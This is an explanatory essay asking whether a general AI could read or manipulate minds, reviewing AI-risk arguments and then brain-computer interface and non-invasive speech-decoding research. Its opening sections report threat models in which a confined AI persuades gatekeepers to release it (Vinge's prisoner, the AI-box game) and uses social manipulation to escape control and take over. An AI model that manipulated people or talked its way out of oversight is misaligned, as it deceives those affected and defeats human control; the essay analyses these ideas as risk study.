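# Could a general AI read or manipulate human minds, and what would it need?

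## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence assume that a general AI, meaning a system that can learn and carry out most intellectual tasks at or above human level, could find out what people think and get them to do what it wants. Such a system would not need robots or weapons of its own, since people would act for it. Writers disagree about how far this ability could go. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, an online essay, holds that any mind produced by evolution probably has discoverable "exploits", weak points like those that hackers look for in software. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, said in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was confident no intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me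 kill myself".

The two positions are less opposed than they look. Caplan's test is very hard because the message is tiny, the act is extreme, and the speaker gets no reply and no second attempt. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed with him on this point even though he put the chance of AI going very badly at more than 10%. A person can accept Caplan's point and still worry about a system that talks to someone every day for a year. Milder forms of the ability already exist. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than expert humans did, although changing someone's mind about a policy or a donation is much less than controlling what they do.

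The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the idea before the systems existed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued against a proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their output safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He argued that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge did not say what the advice would be, and his argument rests entirely on the prisoner's faster thinking.

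In 2002, according to The Spectator, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar situation into a role-play. A person playing the confined AI had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, using only an online chat program and offering nothing of value. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, but at least two of them let it out. This is some evidence that talk alone can persuade a forewarned person, though releasing the AI only meant losing a game.

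The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he listed social manipulation, along with hacking, strategic planning and others, among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. An AI could use it to escape human control and win support. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He also thought that a system might start without the ability and acquire it, for instance by using a talent for AI research to build its own social skills. The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's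 relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

Later writers suggested that an AI might not need superintelligence to manipulate people dangerously well. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, warned that an AI well short of superintelligence might still be dangerous if it were good enough at one crucial thing, and he named social manipulation as a candidate. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

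### Four different abilities

Talk of AI "reading" or "controlling" minds runs together four abilities that work in different ways and need different equipment.

Reading a mind, in the strict sense used here, means recovering the content of a mental state from measurements of the brain. Recovering the words of a patient's dream would be an example. A technician in a sleep clinic who can tell from scalp electrodes that a patient has dozed off is not reading the patient's mind in this sense, because the technician learns what state the patient is in but nothing about its content.

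Mental-state inference means estimating what someone thinks, feels or intends from any kind of evidence. People do it constantly. For example, someone sends a friend a long message, gets back only "fine", and concludes that the friend is annoyed.

Influence works through the ordinary senses to change what a person believes or does. A doctor influences a patient by explaining the risks of smoking, and a shop influences customers with a sign saying that only two items are left. If the stockroom is full, the sign is also manipulation, which is influence that deceives people or exploits weaknesses in how they reason or choose. Researchers use different terms. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational argument and manipulation, and warns that there may be no clear line between the two. For example, a speaker may say nothing false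 but select only the facts that favour one side. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a research talk, separates persuasion from relationship-seeking, in which a system encourages users to treat it as a social partner, but adds that the two often work together.

Writing means changing brain activity directly with a device, bypassing the senses. Some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes deep in the brain, and their tremor subsides when the current comes on, without anyone having to persuade them of anything.

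We can learn little about one of these abilities from evidence about another. A good salesman can persuade people without reading their brain activity, and a machine that transcribed thoughts perfectly would not necessarily know how to change them. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, distinguishes reading from writing in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record brain activity for a computer to use and in some cases also stimulate the brain. niplav argues that a hostile AI with write access might hijack a person, while one with read-only access could learn about human psychology faster but could not take over in that way. niplav also suggests that people have evolved some defence against manipulation through speech and text, because their ancestors lived among others who tried it, but no comparable defence against interference with their neurons.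 *Risks from AI persuasion* uses the same evolutionary reasoning to conclude that there should be no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a human.

### Five requirements

Whichever ability is in question, it helps to ask what a system would need in order to have it. Five things cover most cases:

1. a channel to the person, through which information can pass;
2. data that link signals to mental states;
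3. a model of the person, built from those data, which predicts what they think or how they will respond;
4. a means of acting on them;
5. feedback on what worked.

One example is a chatbot that tries to get customers to switch electricity supplier. Its channel is the chat window, and its data are records of earlier conversations and what those customers did afterwards. It needs a model, built from these data, that is good enough to predict that a particular customer cares more about price than about wind farms. It acts by sending messages, and its feedback is whether the customer switches. If the chatbot uses each result to choose its next message, it forms a closed loop.

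Reading and mental-state inference need only the first three items, although a way to check guesses improves both. Influence and writing need all five. Extra intelligence could help with some requirements more than others. A more intelligent system might build a better model from the same data, but intelligence alone cannot implant an electrode. The channel is easy to get for conversation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* puts the number of people whom AI developers can reach through chat interfaces at almost a billion. Data and feedback are harder to get, because a record of what people wrote does not show what would have changed their minds. This is why the essay on exploits puts so much weight on social media, where software can show different things to millions of people and log what each of them does next.

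Vinge's prisoner illustrates that time to think and feedback are separate requirements. If the masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner, a reply that takes them one minute feels like nearly two years to the prisoner. The prisoner has ample time to refine a model of the masters between messages, but the number of attempts, and the amount learned from each, depend on how often the masters answer.

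### How instruments record the brain

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. What a person sees, says or plans corresponds to patterns of activity across very many neurons. Existing instruments record only a small part of this activity, or a blurred version of it.

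| Method | Position of the sensors | Quantity measured | Timing | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrodes | Inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Spikes of neurons near each tip | Milliseconds | Single neurons |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | On the brain's surface, under the skull | Combined voltage of many thousands of neurons | Milliseconds | Millimetres |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Voltage from large groups of neurons, blurred by the skull | Milliseconds | Centimetres |
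| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Around the head | Weak magnetic fields from the same kind of activity | Milliseconds | About a centimetre |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | A large scanner around the body | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Seconds | Millimetres |

The first two methods require surgery. Microelectrodes give the sharpest signal but cover only a patch of cortex a few millimetres across, so what they pick up depends largely on where the surgeon places them. EEG and MEG need no surgery and follow activity as it happens, but they mix the signals of huge numbers of cells. fMRI can cover the whole brain, but it tracks blood flow rather than electrical activity. Blood flow responds to active neurons with a delay of several seconds, during which a speaker may have said a dozen words. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and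 colleagues (2026) conclude that timing, coverage and signal quality together limit what any later computation can recover.

A decoder performs that computation. It is a trained model that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate of words, images or states. Training it requires calibration data, which are recordings from one person paired with words or stimuli that the researchers already know. These pairs are easy to collect when someone listens to a story, because the audio supplies both the words and their timing. They are much harder to collect for silent thought, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers must also separate the thought from the cue that prompted it.

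An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting the brain activity that an input, such as a sentence, will produce. Researchers can use it to decode by generating many candidate sentences, predicting the activity for each, and keeping the one whose prediction best matches the actual recording.

Both approaches usually lean on a language prior, the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence before any brain data come in. Bayes' rule combines the two sources of evidence:

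P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the words explain the recording, and the second is the prior. Suppose a person tries to say "I would like a cup of…" and the recording fits "key" twice as well as "tea". If the language model rates "tea" a hundred times more probable in that position, the combined odds favour "tea" by fifty to one. This correction is usually useful, but when the person did mean "key", the output is wrong and still reads well. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that the words came from the brain.

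### Bits, entropy and vocabulary size

Information theory lets us measure how much information a recording has to contribute. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Five such questions can single out one word from 32, and six can do so from 64. Picking one of N equally likely words takes log₂ N bits, which is about 5.6 bits for 50 words and about 17 for 125,000.

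Words in real sentences are not equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to that case by averaging over the possible words, each weighted by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a 50-word list is 5.6 bits when all the words are equally likely, and falls to 3.8 bits when one word has a probability of one half and the other 49 share the rest equally. A language prior lowers the entropy in this way at each word of a sentence. The better it predicts the next word, the less information the brain data need to supply.

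A decoder's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of its vocabulary. A blind guess is right 2% of the time with 50 words and 0.0008% of the time with 125,000. If all words are equally likely and errors fall evenly across the wrong ones, a hypothetical decoder that gets 90% of words right from a list of 50 conveys about 4.6 bits per word. Under the same assumptions, one that gets 75% right from a list of 125,000 conveys about 11.9 bits per word, more than twice as much. The kind of task matters as well. Yang and colleagues distinguish three tasks that can all produce a sentence on a screen: choosing from a set of candidates, transcribing exact words, and reconstructing the general meaning.

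Bits per second also measure how much information a link to the brain can carry. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his essay, Vinge judged direct links to the brain feasible at low bit rates and thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help people who had lost speech to a stroke. Conversation at 150 words a minute, counted at 17 bits a word, needs about 42 bits per second.

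The same arithmetic applies to Caplan's ten words. Drawn from a vocabulary of 125,000, they carry at most about 170 bits, enough to pick out one message from about 10⁵¹. Most of those messages are gibberish, and their number doesn't show whether any of them would have the effect he denies. But there are too many to find one by trial and error, so a system looking for such a message would have to use its model of the person to discard nearly all the candidates before sending anything.

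## Reading words through electrodes implanted in the brain

The most accurate reading of words from a human brain so far comes from speech BCIs, implants for people who cannot speak intelligibly because of illness or a stroke. Many users have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The parts of the cortex that direct the mouth and throat stay active, so a person with ALS who tries to talk still generates the commands for each movement, even though the muscles cannot carry them out. Researchers call this attempted speech. Inner speech is words said silently in the head with no attempt to speak. The difference matters here because people attempt speech when they want someone to understand them, whereas most inner speech is private.

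### From voltages to sentences

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that one man with ALS used at home for almost two years. Surgeons placed four electrode arrays in his speech motor cortex, which controls the muscles used to speak. Each array had 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long. Wires through the skin connected the arrays to computers on a cart.

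The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters out the slow fluctuations and divides the signal into bins of 10 to 20 milliseconds. For each electrode and bin, it counts how many times the voltage crosses a threshold, which approximates the number of nearby spikes, and calculates the average power in the frequency range where spikes occur. With 256 electrodes and 20-millisecond bins, the speech decoder receives 512 numbers fifty times a second.

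A neural network turned those numbers into phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. For most of the study, this was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Every 80 milliseconds, it produced a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, for silence, and for a "blank" label meaning no new sound.

Training such a network is awkward, because the participant cannot speak clearly and nobody knows exactly when each phoneme occurred. The researchers know only which sentence he was trying to say. A method called connectionist temporal classification gets round this by considering every possible timing. It merges repeated labels and then deletes blanks, so that "k k – a t" and "k – a a t" both reduce to "k a t", or "cat". The probability of a phoneme sequence y, given a recording x, is a sum over all the label sequences a that reduce to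 y:

P(y | x) = Σₐ Πₜ pₜ(aₜ | x)

Here pₜ(aₜ | x) is the probability the network gives to label aₜ at time step t. Training adjusts the network to raise this sum for the correct sentence.

Language models then choose the words. The first, an n-gram model, estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it. It searches a 125,000-word dictionary for sequences that fit both the phoneme probabilities and ordinary English. Once the user has finished, a larger language model re-ranks the best candidates, and a speech synthesiser can read out the top one in an imitation of the user's former voice.

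### A speech BCI in daily use

NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies the man in the home study as Casey Harrell, who was 45 when he joined the trial. Without the implant, he could communicate at about seven words a minute, either through people who had learned to interpret his speech or by typing with a head-controlled mouse. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to 'speak' again* (2024) reported up to 97% accuracy for an earlier version of the system, but a researcher then had to be present whenever he used it. From day 281 after the operation, his carers could connect the equipment themselves, which took about 20 minutes a day.

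By the end of the study, Harrell had used the BCI for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He also kept a full-time job. At 17 bits a word, his average rate was about 16 bits per second, well below the 100 that Vinge had in mind. The brain signals contributed at most that much, because the language models supplied part of the information.

In tests where Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen, the best decoder got 99.2% of the words right. His own conversation had no script to check against, so he rated each sentence himself. He marked 53.3% as exactly right and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% "mostly correct" (roughly two thirds or more of the words were right), and the remaining 8% or so were wrong.

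Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If the decoder got 99.2% of words right and errors were independent, about 92% of 11-word sentences would be perfect, compared with the 53% he reported. Part of the gap arose because he came to prefer mouthing words without using his voice, which was faster and less tiring but lowered word accuracy to 96.5% in tests. Mouthing is still attempted speech, since he was moving his face. At that accuracy, about 68% of 11-word sentences would be perfect. Card and colleagues also found that fatigue, topic and sentence length affected the results.

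The decoder's errors were often fluent sentences. Harrell rated one output, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct". A stranger reading the transcript could not tell which words he had intended, but Harrell could, and his ratings and corrections also served as feedback. The software retrained the decoder in the background on each day's new sentences, so he rarely had to stop and recalibrate it. On day 600 the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and trained it on all the labelled data collected until then. Few people have supplied so much calibration data, and Harrell did so because he wanted the device to decode his words correctly.

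### The company trials

Two American companies are testing implants designed to work without wires through the skin. Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk, runs a speech trial called VOICE. DecenTrialz's *VOICE* (2025) lists six planned participants at one site, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 2028 as the completion date.

The second participant, Kenneth Shock, has ALS and received his implant in January 2026. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, says that engineers calibrated the decoder by having Shock first say sentences aloud as well as he could, then mouth them, and finally imagine them without moving. In a video the company released in March, the system spoke for him in a synthetic version of his own voice.

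By November, Neuralink had added features that bring the device closer to everyday use. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a participant phoned his wife through the implant and gave commands to Grok, an AI system. The software also detected from his brain activity when he wanted to speak, which had previously required a physical button. These features were prototypes tested with one person, and Neuralink had not published figures for their speed or accuracy.

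In June 2026 the Texas company Paradromics implanted its Connexus device in its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease. The device has a transmitter in the chest and 421 fine wires that reach into the cortex, according to The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival*. In September Paradromics (2026) announced that she had moved on from copying set sentences to choosing her own words, and gave examples that the system had decoded without error. The company also reported distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech. In October Paradromics (2026) said that she was sending text messages and making phone calls independently, and that people from anywhere in the United States could now apply to join the study.

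A few sentences decoded without errors don't establish an error rate, so Harrell's results remain the best measure of what the method can do. But the company trials show that fully implanted hardware can support the same kind of decoding.

### Inner speech as a weaker copy

The results above concern words that people were trying to communicate. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a person's unspoken language the same electrodes pick up. The study included four people, one of whom was Harrell. Two of the others also had ALS, and one of those two could move only his eyes. The fourth had lost clear speech after a stroke.

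The first experiment used seven short words. Participants tried to say each word aloud, mouthed it, imagined it in three ways, heard it, and read it silently. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could identify the word from the recordings. Chance accuracy was 14.3%. For one woman with ALS, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak and 72.6% when she imagined making the movements. For the woman who had had a stroke, it was right 92.1% of the time when she only listened to the words, more often than when she tried to say them.

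Each word produced a similar pattern of activity whether the person attempted it, imagined it or heard it. The patterns differed mainly in size. In one participant, the differences between words were about half as large for inner speech as for attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues suggest that inner speech may be too weak to trigger movement, but they don't rule out that other brain areas block the movement command further along.

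The team next tested whether inner speech was strong enough to decode whole sentences in real time. Three participants silently said sentences shown on a screen. The team had trained the decoders on up to an hour of this inner speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a 50-word vocabulary, the WER was 14%, 24% and 33% for the three participants. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested with two of the participants, it ranged from 26% to 54%.

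The large-vocabulary tests used only 15 to 29 sentences per session, so those figures are imprecise. In the better results, though, the decoder got most words right from a person who was not trying to speak. In a separate analysis, a decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance. A device built to transcribe attempted speech might therefore sometimes pick up words the user meant to keep private.

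### Three tests of private thought

Silently repeating a sentence on request still requires cooperation, so Kunz and colleagues designed tasks in which people might talk to themselves without being told to.

In one task, a participant saw three arrows, such as up, right, up. After they disappeared, she had to move a joystick in those directions from memory. Many people would do this by repeating the words in their head. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of sequences that differed in a single arrow, using only brain activity from the two seconds before she moved. The classifiers did better than chance whichever of the three arrows differed.

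That could have reflected plans for moving the hand, so the team ran two controls. In the first, she remembered a single arrow, which required the same kind of hand movement but was easy to remember without words, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In the second, she memorised a drawing made of three lines and then copied it, and the classifiers failed again. Finally, the researchers told her to remember the arrows either as words or as images, and the classifiers did better when she used words. The effect was weaker in a second participant and appeared only once she had begun to respond. There is good evidence that the electrodes picked up verbal memory, but the classifiers only had to choose between two sequences the researchers already knew.

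In the counting task, Harrell and the woman who had had a stroke looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and silently counted the 10 to 20 that were of one kind. The researchers ran the recordings through an inner-speech decoder and a language model that could output only the words "one" to "twenty". They also removed the model's information about which number usually follows which, so that it could not produce an ascending count on its own. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during each trial, but they did not rise when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences.

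This is strong evidence that some of the count was present in the signal, but much weaker evidence that a machine could have discovered what the participants were doing, because the restricted language model could output only numbers. With the ordinary large-vocabulary model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for the other participant, although each had counted at least ten items.

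The third test came closest to reading free thought. The same two people followed on-screen prompts to think of things such as a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, or to clear their minds. Prompts that called for words produced more decoded text than prompts to clear the mind, averaging 22.3 words against 5.8 for Harrell and 9.3 against 4.6 for the other participant. Most of the text was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers did not publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it represented what the participants had thought.

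The five or so words decoded from a supposedly clear mind may have been stray inner speech, or the decoder may have produced them from noise. Nobody had a transcript of the thoughts to check them against. Frank Willett, the senior author, told Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, that BCIs did not yet have the resolution to decode unconstrained inner speech accurately. He expected accidental leaks to produce garbled output.

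### Keeping inner speech out of the output

If attempted and inner speech look so alike, a decoder needs some way to tell them apart. To look for one, Kunz and colleagues randomly mixed both kinds of trial within the same session. The firing rates that electrodes record drift over time, so if they had compared separate sessions, drift could have looked like a real difference between the two kinds of speech.

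They found that attempting to speak shifted the activity for all seven words in roughly the same direction. To define this "motor-intent" dimension, they averaged the activity over all the words in each condition, giving one average for attempted speech (c_att) and one for inner speech (c_inner). The direction from one to the other, scaled to length 1, is

v = (c_att − c_inner) / ‖c_att − c_inner‖

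Each recording x is a list of numbers, one for every measured feature. The researchers could delete the motor-intent signal from it by subtracting the part that lies along v:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

After this subtraction, a classifier could still identify the words about as well as before, but it more often confused attempted speech with inner speech. The subtracted signal therefore shows whether the person is trying to speak, but little about what they are saying. It was present even in the man who could move only his eyes.

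The team trained a decoder to use this difference by labelling attempted sentences with their phonemes and inner sentences as silence. The decoder transcribed attempted speech almost as well as a conventional one and produced far less output from inner speech. The team tested it only on stored recordings, so its performance in live use is unknown.

That solution doesn't help people who want to communicate by inner speech, so the researchers built a mental password for them. The decoder produced no output until it detected the imagined phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which they chose because few people would think it by accident. In live tests with one participant, the system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%), half of which included the password. Once unlocked, it transcribed her sentences with a WER of about 43% from a 50-word vocabulary.

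Both safeguards protect users from accidents, but they would not stop someone who controlled the software. That person could remove the password check, or change the labels on the inner-speech recordings from silence to the words the user was imagining.

### Training the whole decoder at once

In the usual system, designers train the phoneme network and the language model separately. This is a weakness because reducing phoneme errors does not always improve the sentences, as the language model may be unable to correct the errors that remain. An end-to-end decoder avoids this by using a single network to turn brain activity into a sentence, so training can adjust every stage to improve the final text.

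Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, built such a system, called BIT. They first trained a transformer on 367 hours of recordings, 98 from humans and 269 from monkeys performing movement tasks. The transformer learned to fill in hidden parts of each recording, which required no labels. They next trained it to identify phonemes from attempted speech, and then connected it to a language model that had already learned to process audio.

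On a public benchmark of attempted speech, BIT reduced the word error rate (WER) of end-to-end decoding from 24.69% to 10.22%. The older two-stage design remained more accurate, with a WER of 5.10% when Zhang and colleagues combined their pretrained transformer with a conventional language model. On a newer benchmark of recordings from Harrell, the two-stage version reached 1.76%, compared with 6.67% for a standard recurrent network. Both decoders used the same electrodes in Harrell's brain, so the improvement came from better modelling and from the extra human and monkey recordings used in pretraining. A more intelligent system might extend this kind of gain, although a WER of 1.76% leaves little room for improvement on that task.

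Pretraining helped most with inner speech, where labelled data was scarce. Researchers had more than 10,000 labelled sentences of attempted speech from each benchmark participant, but only 500 to 712 sentences of inner speech. Pretraining cut the word error rate for imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary by about 40% compared with training the same type of network from scratch. Data from other people, and even other species, can therefore replace some of the calibration data a decoder would otherwise need from its user. BIT isn't ready for live conversation, because its transformer uses activity from later in a sentence to interpret earlier parts, and the end-to-end version takes about a second per sentence.

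### What this route requires

The first requirement is surgery to implant the electrodes, and most people who have had it are volunteers with severe paralysis. That could change if companies begin to sell implants to healthy people. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that Neuralink hoped to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030.

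The electrodes must also be in the right place. Kunz and colleagues used brain scans to plan each operation, but some arrays still yielded no usable speech signal. In the stroke patient, arrays in an area that controls the hand picked up no decodable words. In another participant, two arrays aimed at a speech area recorded very little spiking. Motor cortex may not be the best place to look for inner speech. Willett told Goldman that his group wanted to explore regions associated with language or hearing, which might contain a more faithful signal.

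Calibration is harder to obtain without the person's help. For inner speech, the person has to silently repeat known sentences while the equipment records, and the researchers have to trust that they are doing it. An unwilling person could think of something else. A decoder trained on attempted speech picks up some inner speech without any examples of it, but the person must still have cooperated in that training. Pretraining on other people's recordings reduces the data needed from each user, but BIT still required hundreds of labelled sentences.

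Finally, the thought has to take the form of words. The classifiers got no usable signal from the participant who pictured a drawing instead of describing it to herself. Kunz and colleagues think decoding from motor cortex may be limited to concrete verbal activities such as counting, rehearsing a list or recalling song lyrics. They note that people differ in how much they talk to themselves, and that researchers still disagree about how far thinking depends on language. Someone may decide to leave a party without saying "I want to go home" in their head, and even a perfect transcript of their inner speech would miss that decision.

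## Reading the brain from outside the skull

Very few healthy people have electrodes in their brains, so a system that read ordinary people's thoughts would have to use sensors outside the head. These pick up a weaker and more mixed signal than implants do. In 2026 researchers used them to recover about six words in ten from sentences that volunteers were typing, far more than earlier methods had. Attempts to recover silent thoughts have done much worse.

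### What distance does to the signal

A sensor outside the head is a few centimetres from the nearest neurons, too far to detect the spikes of single cells as a microelectrode can. It registers only the summed activity of tens of thousands of neurons that are active together. If two thoughts differ only in which individual cells fire, they may look identical from outside.

EEG is also limited because bone conducts electricity poorly. Currents spread sideways on their way to the scalp, so each electrode records a blend of signals from a wide area, and its neighbours record almost the same blend. Adding more electrodes helps less and less. Magnetic fields pass through bone with little distortion, so MEG gives a sharper picture, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips*.

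MEG is difficult because the magnetic fields it measures are so faint. A typical brain response measures about 100 femtotesla at the sensor, and the Earth's magnetic field is roughly half a billion times stronger. Lifts, passing cars and mains wiring also drown out the signal, so hospitals put the scanner in a room lined with shielding metal. Most scanners use liquid helium to cool their sensors, which makes the helmet heavy and fixes it in place. Even a normal keyboard disturbs the recording, so researchers used a keyboard with nonmagnetic silver springs for the typing experiments described below.

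The blood's slow response limits fMRI. Blood oxygen takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so all the words a listener hears in that time affect the same image. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* identifies this overlap as the barrier to recovering exact words with fMRI. A faster scanner would not remove the overlap, because the delay is in the blood vessels.

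Researchers can reduce noise by repeating a stimulus and averaging the recordings. If the noise is independent each time, averaging n repeats divides it by √n, so a hundred repeats cut it to a tenth. In the same study, accuracy rose quickly with averaging, but from a single presentation the decoder picked the right word out of 50 only 20% of the time, compared with 39.5% for an earlier implant. A passing thought occurs once, so results that depend on averaging are little evidence that a decoder could read one.

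### The fMRI decoder of 2023

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to decode language from slow changes in the brain's blood flow. The method searches for a whole passage whose combined effect would explain the recording, instead of trying to isolate each word.

The researchers first built an encoding model for each participant. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. A language model converted the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, a regression then estimated how the response depends on those numbers.

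To decode a new recording, the language model proposes words that could follow the text produced so far. The encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended sequence S, and the software scores the match:

score(S) = −½ (r − r̂(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂(S))

Here r is the recorded activity and r̂(S) is the prediction. The matrix Σ describes how much noise makes the voxels vary, separately and together, so a mismatch in a reliable voxel worsens the score more than one in a noisy voxel. The software keeps the sequences with the best scores and extends each by another word, a method called beam search.

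The output usually matched only the general meaning of the original. In one story, a woman mentions that she has no driver's licence. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) quotes the decoder's output for one listener: "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The study's supplement prints the output for all three listeners. The second listener's was about getting a licence so that a mother could have her child out of the house, and the third's was about needing a cab to get to work. All three involve getting around by car, so they preserve some of the meaning, but nobody could work out the woman's sentence from them. The decoder did worse on other passages. While two characters lit cigarettes with their last match, one output described a needle full of blood.

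The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives word error rates of 92 to 94% for an earlier fMRI study, which did not aim to recover exact words. The study's decoder also generated rough descriptions of silent films as people watched them. When participants silently told themselves one of five short stories, the researchers could identify which one from the output, although choosing among five known stories requires only about 2.3 bits of information.

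Tang and colleagues also tested whether the method threatened privacy. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and training required hours of willing listening. Participants could also stop a decoder trained on their own brain from reproducing a story they were hearing, either by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. When several speakers talked at once, the output matched the one the participant was attending to. The decoder evidently depends on what occupies a person's attention. People can use that to hide a thought, but only if they know when the scanner is recording and can keep their mind on something else.

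### Less scanning, and thoughts that are not in words

Researchers soon reduced the hours of training required from each new person. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) took most of the training data from other people. Two reference participants listened to ten hours of stories, which was enough to build a decoder for each. The new participant spent only 70 minutes in the scanner, either listening to stories or watching silent films that the reference participants had also seen.

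Because everyone had responded to the same material, the researchers could fit a converter that predicts each voxel in a reference brain from the activity in the new one. They passed later recordings from the new participant through the converter and decoded them as if they had come from the reference brain. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the results were 9.2 standard deviations above chance with a converter fitted on stories and 8.3 with one fitted on films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the participant's own data, about eight times as much scanning as the converter needed, scored 15.3.

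The version with films matters for privacy because a person could watch them without realising that the recording would help somebody decode language. Tang and Huth point out that participants must still cooperate, but that it becomes harder to see how the data people give relates to the data others can extract. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* applies the same idea to encoding models, using silent films to transfer a model built from five hours of stories to a new person.

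Data from other people are still a poor substitute for a person's own when training a decoder. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people and found that adding more hours per person improved decoding more than adding more people did.

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, studied mental content that people may never put into words. He also used fMRI, but ran the calculation in the other direction, using linear models to convert the brain activity evoked by a video into the features that a language model would compute for its caption. Software then started from candidate descriptions and repeatedly replaced words, keeping changes that brought the text's features closer to those decoded from the brain.

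The descriptions captured what people were watching, even when Horikawa left out the brain areas usually associated with language. The method also worked, to some extent, when people recalled a video. This goes beyond what speech implants can do, since people can picture a scene without describing it to themselves. However, the participants were recalling particular videos on request, and the software generated the words. A caption can show that someone is picturing a dog on a beach, but not whether they are remembering a holiday or planning one.

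### Typed sentences and Brain2Qwerty

The best results for sentences that people produce themselves come from a group at Meta. Its first system, Brain2Qwerty v1, used recordings from 35 skilled typists in Spain. According to Dolan, volunteers read a Spanish sentence of five to eight words, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory. As they typed, the screen showed only a small square that turned slightly with each keystroke, so that eye movements from reading would not contaminate the recording. For each key press, a neural network used half a second of brain activity to estimate which key the person had pressed.

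The average character error rate was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG. The task and the software were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the sensors. The preprint *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) acknowledges that v1 needed recordings aligned with the keystrokes, so the software knew when the person had typed each character, information that a real mind reader would lack.

Version 2 removed that requirement. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each, collecting about 22,000 typed sentences in all. Participants heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text.

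*Text Without Typing*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the decoder's three stages. An encoder network turns continuous brain activity into a sequence of characters. A second network uses the predicted spaces to group the encoder's internal representations by word, then converts them into input for a language model. That model, a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned on these data, then corrects the sentence.

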